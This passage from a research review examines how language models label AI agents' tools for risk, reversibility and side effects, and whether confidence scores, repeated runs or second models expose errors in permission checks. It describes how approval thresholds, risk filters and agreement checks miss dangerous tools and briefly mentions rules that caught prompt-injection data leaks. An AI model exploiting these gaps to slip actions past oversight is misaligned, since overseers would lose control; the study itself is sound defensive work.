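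### What each addition buys

The studies differ in what they let the model see, which makes their scores hard to compare directly:

| Test | Tool or action | Arguments | State | Definitions in the prompt | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan's classifier | Full specification | No | No | Yes | People who read the same text |
| Kang and colleagues, one-word prompt | Name only | Yes | No | One sentence | None |
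| *From Interaction to Impact* | Description of the action | As shown on screen | Screens | In three of four prompts | People who saw the same screens |
| Zheng and colleagues | Element on the page | As shown on the page | Page | Yes | People who could try the action |

Studies have tested the separate effects of only definitions, examples, reasoning and the form of the page. In the phone study, adding the category definitions raised the accuracy of GPT-4 with screenshots by 25 points but lowered that of Gemini 1.5 Flash by 13. Adding labelled examples as well changed the scores by −2 to +4 points. Reasoning raised the scores of both versions of GPT-4 and of Gemini by 8 to 12 points, and slightly lowered those of the other two models.

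The form in which a model receives the state also affects its score. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that read the page as text scored about 48%, some 10 points more than the version that read screenshots. After training, the screenshot version did better, scoring about 80% against about 69% for text. Zheng and colleagues did not test a model with no page at all, so their results don't show how much seeing the state helps. None of these studies measured how much it helps to know the call's arguments or the service's own rules, such as a policy that allows free cancellation for 24 hours.

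The history of a session can matter too. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an agent and applied a rule that raises any call that can send data out to R4 once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. The rule would have paused all 29 harmful actions that they could trace to an attack, while a rule that asked before every write would have paused 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the first rule needed only 9 more requests for approval than the second (1,904 instead of 1,895). All 11 extra catches came from treating web page fetches as a way to leak data. The gain came entirely from a program that kept track of what the agent had already done, with no model judging the calls.

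A similar lookup would resolve the refund example. A model can't tell from the specification whether the customer has withdrawn the money, but an agent with a read-only tool for account balances could check before making the call. None of these tests let the model look anything up before it answered.

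## Risk ratings given by models to large collections of tools

Labelling by hand is slow, so tests that use human labels cover at most a few thousand actions, and usually only about a hundred tools. Researchers who want to describe tens of thousands of tools, or a million calls, count labels assigned by language models, and people check at most a small sample of those labels.

### Five levels for 6,108 tools

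Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, needed risk labels for a practical purpose. When an agent has thousands of tools available, a retrieval program usually picks the few that best match the user's request and shows the agent only those. Li and colleagues built a program that also moves risky tools down the list, using this scale:

| Level | Definition |
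|---|---|
| 1, safe | Read-only, with no side effects or sensitive access |
| 2, low | Minor reversible actions, or access to non-sensitive personal data |
| 3, medium | Access to sensitive data, or persistent writes |
| 4, high | Irreversible actions, security controls or system-level permissions |
| 5, critical | Large-scale harm, system intrusion or severe loss of privacy |

Three models rated every tool: the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI), and Alibaba's Qwen. Each saw only the tool's name and description, without the input schema, and returned a single number. The researchers kept the level if all three agreed, took the median if the ratings were one level apart, and reviewed the tool themselves if the ratings were two or more levels apart.

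| Collection | Tools | Same level | One level apart | Two or more apart | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraTool | 2,032 | 45.7% | 37.7% | 16.6% | 0.52 |
| Seal-Tools | 4,076 | 84.4% | 4.8% | 10.8% | 0.86 |

In total, 777 tools (12.7%) went to human review. Li and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on UltraTool to its more varied tools and more abstract descriptions.

As a check, an expert in agents rated 150 randomly chosen tools without seeing the final labels. The expert chose the same level for 60.0% of the tools and came within one level for 77.3%. Agreement was low, with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, of 0.36. About 62% of the final labels are level 1, so a rater who gave every tool a 1 would have matched the labels about as often as the expert did.

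The expert's ratings and the final labels were two or more levels apart on 34 of the 150 tools. Most of these tools had vague descriptions of access to personal, financial or health data, and the expert rated them higher than their final labels. If the expert was right, the labels are too low for many tools that read sensitive data. The check provides much less evidence about dangerous tools. Only 347 of the 6,108 tools have a final label of 3 or higher, so a random sample of 150 would contain about nine of them.

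The researchers' own reviews seem to have gone the other way, toward lower ratings. The models' ratings were two levels apart for 440 of the Seal-Tools tools, so at least one model must have rated each of them 3 or higher. Only 72 Seal-Tools tools ended up at level 3 or higher, which means at least 368 of the disputed tools received a 1 or a 2. Two sets of careful readers therefore resolved doubtful descriptions in opposite directions, and the tools' text isn't enough to determine which set was right.

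### Three properties in one number

The prompt told the models to consider how far an action's impact extends, whether it is reversible and how sensitive the data is, and then to return one number. Three invented tools show what the number hides:

| Invented tool | Can the change be undone? | How sensitive is the data? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a patient's medical records | Nothing changes | Very | 3 |
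| Saves a note in a shared folder | Yes, by deleting the note | Not very | 2 or 3 |
| Permanently deletes an empty draft | No | Not at all | 4 |

The rubric rates deleting the empty draft as riskier than reading the medical records, although most people would worry more about the records. Saving the note fits two levels because it is both a minor reversible action and a persistent write. The final number doesn't preserve the separate answers, so a client could not reliably use these labels to ask for confirmation only before irreversible actions.

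Li and colleagues used the labels both to train their program and to score it. On UltraTool, an ordinary retrieval program filled 17.6% of the places in its top-five lists with tools labelled level 3 or higher. The strictest version of their program cut this to 7.3%, partly by reading the labels directly and normally limiting each list to one such tool. This shows that the program avoids tools labelled as risky, but a dangerous tool labelled 1 would pass the filter and count as safe in the results.

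The filter also hides tools that users need. For requests that required a tool at level 3 or higher, a version trained only on relevance included a suitable one in its top five 66% of the time, compared with 40% for the strictest version. A label that overstates a tool's risk could therefore stop an agent from doing legitimate work.

### An audit of published skills

Ling, Zhong and Huang (*Agent Skills*, 2026) applied a similar method to 40,285 skills from a public marketplace. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. One model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, read each skill's name, description and full instruction file, which is much more text than a tool specification. They prompted the model to assume the worst plausible outcome.

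| Level | Definition | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|
| L0, safe | Only reads public or non-sensitive data | 54% |
| L1, privacy risk | Reads private data and changes nothing | 5% |
| L2, moderate | Changes something, but with limited scope or in a generally reversible way | 30% |
| L3, critical | Moves money, destroys data, changes passwords or system settings, or runs arbitrary commands | 9% |

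The shares add up to only 98%. Software engineering had the highest share of L3 skills (14%), while 75% of content creation skills were L0. Productivity skills were most often L2 (46%), because many of them edit documents or send messages.

Unlike Li and colleagues' scale, this one separates private reads from changes, but it still combines reversibility with scope. Its examples of L2 include sending a draft email. Kovalenko and Redchych class sending an email as destructive, so the 9% would probably be higher under their definition.

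Ling and colleagues report no comparison of the labels with human judgement. They publish some of the model's reasons for L3 ratings, and one looks like a false alarm. It describes a skill that handles "financial assets through balances and trade history". Reading balances is L1 under the written definitions, unless the skill can also move the money, which the reason doesn't mention. The required output format also put the reason after the level, so the model chose the level before explaining it.

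The prompt may have encouraged such errors by telling the model to look for shell commands, API keys and authentication tokens, since a harmless guide to setting up a programming project often contains all three. This could inflate the L3 share for software engineering in particular, so even the comparison between categories is reliable only if the model makes similar errors in each.

These are also percentages of listings, not of distinct skills. About 46% of the listings share a name with at least one other, and if the model misread a widely copied skill, the same mistake could be counted many times.

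### Ratings of calls in real use

A catalogue may list skills and tools that never run. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead covers what agents did, using a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. Claude rated each call's risk from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (could cause substantial harm), and its autonomy on a similar scale. Claude also judged whether the action was reversible and whether a person was involved.

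Claude saw the conversation before the call and the developer's instructions to the agent, so it had far more to go on than a specification. By its ratings:

- 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer
- 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions
- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way

The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk, while trading cryptocurrency without supervision averaged 2.2, although a trade moves money and a retrieval changes nothing. It is hard to tell whether this is a mistake, because Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each score so that it could account for unforeseen circumstances. Anthropic recommends using the scores only to compare actions.

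Anthropic lists other limits. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying calls, so they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could. Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the 80% and 73% figures are upper bounds. It also could not tell real actions from tests, and several of the riskiest groups appear to be security evaluations. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so the 0.8% figure may not hold for agents in banks or hospitals.

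The post gives no error rate for the 0.8% and refers readers to an appendix for the definition and validation. The error rate matters a great deal for such a small share. Let *p* be the true share of irreversible calls, *m* the share of those that the model misses, and *f* the share of reversible calls that it wrongly labels irreversible. Then:

measured share = *p* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*

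and therefore:

*p* = (measured share − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

The table shows what a measured share of 0.8% would mean under four invented pairs of error rates.

| Missed effects (*m*) | False alarms (*f*) | True share (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 0% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 0.5% | About 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 0% |

A model that was right about 99.2% of reversible calls could produce the whole 0.8% figure from false alarms. Ruling this out would require checking many calls, since finding no false alarms among 300 reversible calls would show only that the rate was probably below 1%. The figure is good evidence that irreversible calls were a small minority in this traffic, because a much larger share would require the model to miss most of them. It is too imprecise to distinguish a true share of 0.4% from one of 1.6%. A later survey with the same model and prompt could still detect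 a large rise if the error rates stayed about the same.

*How are AI agents used?* takes its stakes scores from O*NET, a US government database that scores the impact of the decisions people make in each occupation, instead of asking a model to rate stakes directly. A model still has to match each tool to a kind of work, and according to *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026), the finer-grained matches are less reliable. The scores also describe the work rather than the tool, so a tool that displays an account balance and one that empties the account could receive the same score.

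### Developers' annotations as an answer key

Developers know what their tools do, and MCP lets them describe that behavior in `readOnlyHint` and other annotations. If enough of them did this accurately, researchers could score a model's labels against the annotations for thousands of tools with very little work.

Two surveys counted how many tools have annotations. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from those in the official registry that run on the user's own computer, and tried to start each one once. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, requested a tool list from all 9,234 of the registry's remote servers, which run on someone else's computer, and 4,838 returned at least one tool.

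| | Afsar | Trofimov and Novikov |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 2,766 | 98,291 |
| Tools without any annotation | 58.8% | 26.0% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | Not reported | 47.2% |

A single publisher accounts for 45% of the tools in the larger survey, and all of its tools have all four hints. Scoring models against the hints in the whole collection would largely measure their agreement with that publisher's template. Hand-picked collections are misleading too. Afsar found that 41.5% of the tools lacked annotations in a set of 24 well-known servers, 16 of which started, compared with 58.8% in the random sample.

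In the random sample, every server with tools had annotations on either all of them or none. Excluding unannotated tools would therefore remove 122 of 194 servers. Developers who annotate their tools may also write clearer descriptions, so the test could be easier than real use. Using the protocol's cautious defaults for unannotated tools would be worse, because a weather tool would count as mutating and destructive, and a model that correctly called it read-only would be marked wrong.

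The labels provide the least coverage of high-risk tools. In the larger survey, 65.8% of tools set `destructiveHint`, but the hint is meaningful only for tools that are not read-only. Only 12.9% of tools had a meaningful value, and 3.1%, or about 3,000, were marked destructive. About four in five tools that set the hint were also marked read-only, so a model that labelled all of them read-only would be about 80% accurate.

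The declarations can also be wrong, and neither survey called a tool to check. Yao and colleagues came closest, by comparing declarations with two models' readings of the tools' code. The models agreed on whether a tool was destructive for 89% of 366 tools (kappa 0.70), and 269 were ultimately counted as destructive. When the results were weighted to represent all the tools that their program had flagged, about 5.4% of the destructive tools had no confirmation step on the server and were declared read-only or non-destructive. Including the destructive tools that the program had missed raised the share to at least 10.6%.

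Some of these contradictions probably come from different definitions, because Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive and a developer may not. They also don't report how many harmless tools had a destructive label. Waghmare and Sufi's comparison of developers' hints with their own registry doesn't resolve this either, because the registry's labels are drafts.

No published study appears to compare labels that a model assigned from the specification alone with developers' annotations. Such a study would need someone to read the code wherever the two differed, since either label could be wrong, or the two could reflect different definitions of "destructive".

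## Whether confidence and repeated answers reveal the errors

If people have to check every label a model gives a tool, the model saves them little work. They could check far fewer if something in the output showed which labels were likely to be wrong. Possible signals are the model's stated confidence, whether its answer changes when a developer repeats the question, and whether a second model gives the same label. These signals help only if low confidence or disagreement is more common on the tools that the model gets wrong.

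### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the labels it rates 0.9 are correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual measure, the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

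calibration error = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin / all answers) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a model labels 100 tools, gives every label a confidence of 0.9, and gets 69 right. All the answers fall into one bin, so the calibration error is |0.69 − 0.90| = 0.21.

*CALIBER* (2026) describes how a model that always states its average accuracy can look well calibrated without indicating which answers are wrong. If the model above rated every label 0.69, its calibration error would be 0, but a person would not know which 31 labels to check.

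AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and 1 means that every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better.

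| Invented model, 69 of 100 labels right | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates every label 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.5 |
| Rates every label 0.69 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Rates right labels 0.9 and wrong labels 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 1 |

The model that gives its wrong labels a confidence of 0.3 has a worse calibration error than the one that always gives 0.69, but only the first model's confidence would show a person which labels are wrong.

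The calibration error also depends on how many bins the researchers choose. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested 12 models on events that are close to unpredictable, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The models could decline to forecast. For the 257 forecasts they gave, the calibration error was 0.079 with 5 bins, 0.211 with 10 and 0.208 with 15, so the same forecasts look fairly well calibrated with 5 bins and badly calibrated with 10 or 15.

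Wide bins can hide errors that point in opposite directions, as in this invented case with 100 labels:

| Confidence bin | Labels | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 50 | 0.82 | 98% | 0.16 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.98 | 82% | 0.16 |
| Both together, 0.8 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.90 | 90% | 0 |

With two bins the calibration error is 0.16, and with one it is 0. Wide bins probably hid error in Aggarwal's forecasts in a similar way. When the models put the chance of an event at 55% to 65%, it happened 35.3% of the time, and when they put it at 35% to 45%, it happened 66.7% of the time. A wide bin around 50% would mix these forecasts, and most of the error would cancel out. Aggarwal therefore relies on measures without bins. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.250 a model would get by always answering 50%.

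### No calibration figure for tool effects

Nobody seems to have published the calibration error of a language model's stated confidence about a tool's side effects, reversibility or risk. For reversibility, calibration is hard to measure without reliable labels. In Waghmare and Sufi's registry, only about half of the draft labels that Sufi reviewed matched his own ratings, so a confident model could look well calibrated against one set of labels and overconfident against the other.

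The closest result comes from *NEXUS* (2026), a system that decides whether to let an agent's planned tool calls go ahead. Its researchers trained a simple statistical model on part of a set of 428 invented cases to estimate how likely a plan is to be unsafe. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that turns raw scores into probabilities, cut the model's calibration error by a factor of about 6.5. But the model is given nine features of each plan, including whether it contains an irreversible step, so the result doesn't show how well anyone can judge irreversibility from a specification.

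Rescaling is also a limited remedy. A method that keeps the scores in the same order can't move a wrong label below a right one, so it leaves AUROC unchanged. Other methods can lose useful information. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) estimated how likely tool calls written by Llama models were to be correct. Two standard recalibration methods reached a low calibration error by giving nearly every call the average success rate, which gave little help in deciding which calls to trust.

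### Three tools below the threshold

Yan's classifier gives a confidence score with its labels. If the score is below 0.6, the system prompts the user before the tool runs instead of applying the rule for the predicted category. Only 3 of the 120 tools in the test set scored below 0.6.

Yan doesn't state which run these three tools come from. If it is the run behind the agreement figures for all 120 tools (72.5% for exact sets and 90.0% for the main action), the threshold missed nearly all of the errors. Those figures mean that 33 tools had an inexact set of action labels and 12 had the wrong main action. The table gives the best case, in which the model was wrong about all three of the doubtful tools:

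| Error | All 120 tools | The 117 tools above the threshold, at best |
|---|---|---|
| Inexact label set | 33 (27.5%) | 30 (25.6%) |
| Wrong main action | 12 (10.0%) | 9 (7.7%) |

At least 30 of the 33 inexact sets and 9 of the 12 wrong main actions therefore had a confidence of 0.6 or more. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) uses "coverage" for the share of answers that a system keeps and "risk" for the error rate among those answers. The 0.6 threshold has a coverage of 97.5% and barely lowers the risk.

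The threshold may be too low, so this doesn't prove that the model was overconfident. If it rated most tools around 0.75 and got about three quarters of the label sets right, it would be well calibrated, and nearly every tool would still pass.

How high it should be depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that a needless prompt costs *c*, that acting on a wrong label costs *L*, and that the confidence *p* is well calibrated. Acting without asking then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *L*, so the system should ask whenever:

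*p* < 1 − *c* / *L*

A threshold of 0.6 is right if a wrong label is 2.5 times as bad as a prompt. If it is 20 times as bad, which seems more realistic for a tool that deletes files, the threshold should be 0.95. Yan reports results only for 0.6, so it isn't known how many tools a stricter threshold would flag or how many of the errors it would catch.

### What a prompt buys

Yan also simulated how the classifier's mistakes would affect a user's rules by setting a "never" rule for each type of action in turn. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked, and it stopped 4% of the tools that the rule should have allowed. When the system sent low-confidence cases to the user, the share of tools that should have been blocked but could pass without review fell from 14% to 11%. The share of allowed tools that the system stopped or asked about rose from 4% to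 7%.

Both figures moved by three points, but they are shares of different groups. Take an invented collection of 1,000 tools, of which 100 can delete data and 900 cannot:

| | Without prompts | With prompts for doubtful tools |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting tools that slip through | 14 of 100 | 11 of 100 |
| Harmless tools stopped or asked about | 36 of 900 | 63 of 900 |

The user sees prompts about 27 more harmless tools and gets a chance to catch 3 more dangerous ones. If half of the tools could delete data, the numbers would be 15 and 15. Users therefore see the most prompts about harmless tools per error caught when most of an agent's tools are read-only.

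The confidence score carries some information. If the simulation covered the same 120 tools, picking three at random would have caught about 2.5% of the missed effects and lowered the 14% figure by less than half a point. The figure fell by three points, so low confidence was much more common among the tools with missed effects.

A prompt also doesn't guarantee that the user will stop the action. In Yan's experiment, 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 scripted actions. One group wrote their own rules in advance, mostly choosing "ask", and approved 133 of the 199 prompts about actions that went beyond the assigned task. If users approved the same share of the extra prompts here, only one of the three points would turn into blocked actions. The agent in the experiment was scripted and its actions had no real consequences, so the share in practice could be quite different.

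### Signs of doubt in other labelling tasks

Tests on other subjects are only indirect evidence about tools, and their results are mixed. The most encouraging test resembles the tool task because it also asks models to sort short technical descriptions into fixed categories. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) had seven models label 1,097 records of laboratory tests on chemical compounds and state their confidence. High-confidence labels differed from the reference labels at most 5% of the time. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS 20B gave any labels medium confidence, and those labels differed 33% and 100% of the time, respectively. The researchers suggest accepting high-confidence labels that match the existing records and sending the rest to a person.

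A model can also answer "Unsure" instead of giving a number. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) used this option to classify 1,723 applications by features such as how they store their configuration. On 50 applications labelled by people, the answers other than "Unsure" were 98.3% accurate. But the model was unsure about at least one feature in 529 applications (31%), which the researchers had to resolve separately. Yan's threshold sent 2.5% of the tools to a person and left most of the errors in place. The comparison is loose because an application's configuration is easier to establish than a tool's consequences.

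Accurate classifiers don't always have reliable confidence scores. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models, which judge whether text is safe. Two of the most accurate, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, had less reliable confidence scores than the researchers' new model. The researchers also measured the share of cases that each model got wrong with confidence above 90%. This measure would be useful for tool labels, because a review threshold of 90% or lower would miss all of these errors.

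Text can also make a model more willing to commit without making it better informed. Aggarwal let models answer, search or decline, and showed them either a short panel of market data or a long one. Claude Sonnet 5, the model in Yan's classifier, gave a forecast in 4.2% of cases with the short panel and 62.5% with the long one. When Aggarwal replaced the technical indicators with numbers from the wrong date, the model gave a forecast in 70.8% of cases. Four of the 12 models never gave a forecast, so the effect is not universal. The panels covered prices, not tools, but a long, professional-looking tool description that leaves out what the tool does could have a similar effect.

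### Asking the same model again

A developer can also look for doubt by having the model classify the same tool repeatedly. Yan had the model classify 10 difficult tools and 10 clear ones from the test set, each 10 times from scratch.

| Label | Difficult tools whose label changed | Clear tools whose label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Action type | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Data sensitivity | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
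| Externality | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Yan chose the tools to be either difficult or clear, so these numbers aren't estimates for tools in general. But the answers did vary more between runs for tools that a person finds ambiguous. Tools with unstable answers generally had lower confidence scores too, but some stayed above 0.6, so repeating the question reveals uncertainty that can't be detected with the threshold alone.

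The system classifies each tool once and stores the result. If a tool's label varies between runs, the stored label depends on chance, so two people who install the same tool and write the same rules may get different protection. Repeating the classification ten times would take ten model calls per tool, but only when the system first discovers it.

Getting the same answer in several runs doesn't establish that the answer is stable or correct. A tool that gets a different label in 10% of runs has a 35% chance (0.9 to the power of 10) of getting its usual label in all 10 runs. A model can also be wrong in the same way every time. Yan doesn't report whether the tools with unstable labels were the ones the model had mislabelled, which a developer would need to know.

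Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often repeated answers that agree are correct, using other questions. In a graduate course, 53 people drew 50 answers to each question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, for a total of 265,000 answers. Ding defined agreement as the share of the 50 that gave the most common answer. The results below are for GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, and the rows don't all cover the same questions.

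| Model | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Most common answer wrong on those questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |

The largest model gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than the mini version. Ding saw the same pattern in a smaller test of Claude models, where Claude Opus 4.7 was more consistent than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and slightly less accurate. Across all the models and question sets in the main study, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness was only 0.20 to 0.59. The finding that consistency can grow without accuracy carries over to tool specifications, but the error rates don't, because these questions are much harder than most specifications.

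Some of the agreement came from the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the four options, GPT-4.1 settled on the same answer in every order for only 56% of 48 questions, and GPT-4.1 mini for 35%. A fixed list of categories in a tool classifier's prompt could likewise make its answers look more consistent than they are. Listing the categories in a different order on each run would be a stricter test than repeating an identical prompt and would cost no more.

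Ding also compared agreement among repeated answers with stated confidence on 50 GPQA questions. Agreement had a rank correlation with correctness of 0.31, and stated confidence 0.21, but 50 questions are too few to tell which is the better signal. Averaging the rankings of agreement, stated confidence and a third signal cut the calibration error to 0.13, from 0.30 or more for each signal alone.

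In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 1,000 factual questions. They compared stated confidence with the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer while writing it. Stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after they accounted for the probability. The two signals therefore don't carry quite the same information, which is a reason to expect that combining them can help.

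### Asking a second model

Comparing two models' answers can catch many errors if the models make unrelated mistakes. Suppose each model misses 10% of mutating tools, and the system asks the user whenever either model labels a tool mutating. If their errors are unrelated, both models miss only 1% of mutating tools. If the second model repeats 80% of the first one's misses, both miss 8%, which is only slightly better than the 10% missed by one model alone.

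Different models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. Accurate models did this more often than inaccurate ones, so choosing two good models makes the problem worse. Using models from different companies doesn't remove it. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on Ding's questions, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases, compared with about 5 expected by chance.

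Majority voting can't correct an error that most of the models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions, and the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

Disagreement among models can still reveal errors that a majority vote makes. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the majority was wrong on 15.7%, so some model was right on about nine in ten of the questions the majority got wrong. Asking a person to review every question on which the 15 models disagreed would have caught most of the majority's errors, but it would also have flagged many correct answers. With two or three models, this rule would catch far fewer errors.

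There are two small pieces of evidence for tools. The two Anthropic models that helped to label functions for *CAREFUL-Bench* agreed on 48 of 49 writes, so checking for disagreement between them would have flagged almost nothing, even among the functions that divided the human annotators. Li and colleagues reviewed only the 12.7% of tools whose risk ratings from three models were two or more levels apart. An expert checked a random sample of 150 tools, which should include about 19 of the reviewed ones. The expert's rating was two or more levels away from the final label on 34 tools. Even if all 19 were among those 34, the three models had agreed to within one level on the other 15 or so. If the expert was right about those tools, the models shared the error and their ratings were too close to trigger a review.

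Tool specifications make shared errors especially likely, because every model reads the same text. If a tool such as `get_report` sends a notification that its description leaves out, the specification gives no reason to suspect a side effect. Different models would probably all label the tool read-only, with high confidence and on every run.
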